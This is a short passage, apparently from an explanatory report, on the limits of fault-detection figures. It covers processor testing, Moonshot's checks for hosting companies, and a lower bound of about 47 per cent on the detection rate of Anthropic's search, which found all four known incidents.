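The figures for faulty processors are more useful because engineers tested machines whether or not anyone had complained about them, and recorded how many they tested. Moonshot's checks could provide similar figures for hosting companies. But such figures include only the faults that the tests can detect.

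Investigators can sometimes estimate what a search misses by checking whether it finds cases they already know about. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents. If each was an independent trial, the same reasoning as the rule of three supports only the conclusion that the detection rate is above 47 per cent, because a search with that rate would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05). Even that bound may be too high, since staff designed the search after studying those four incidents, and it may be worse at finding other kinds.
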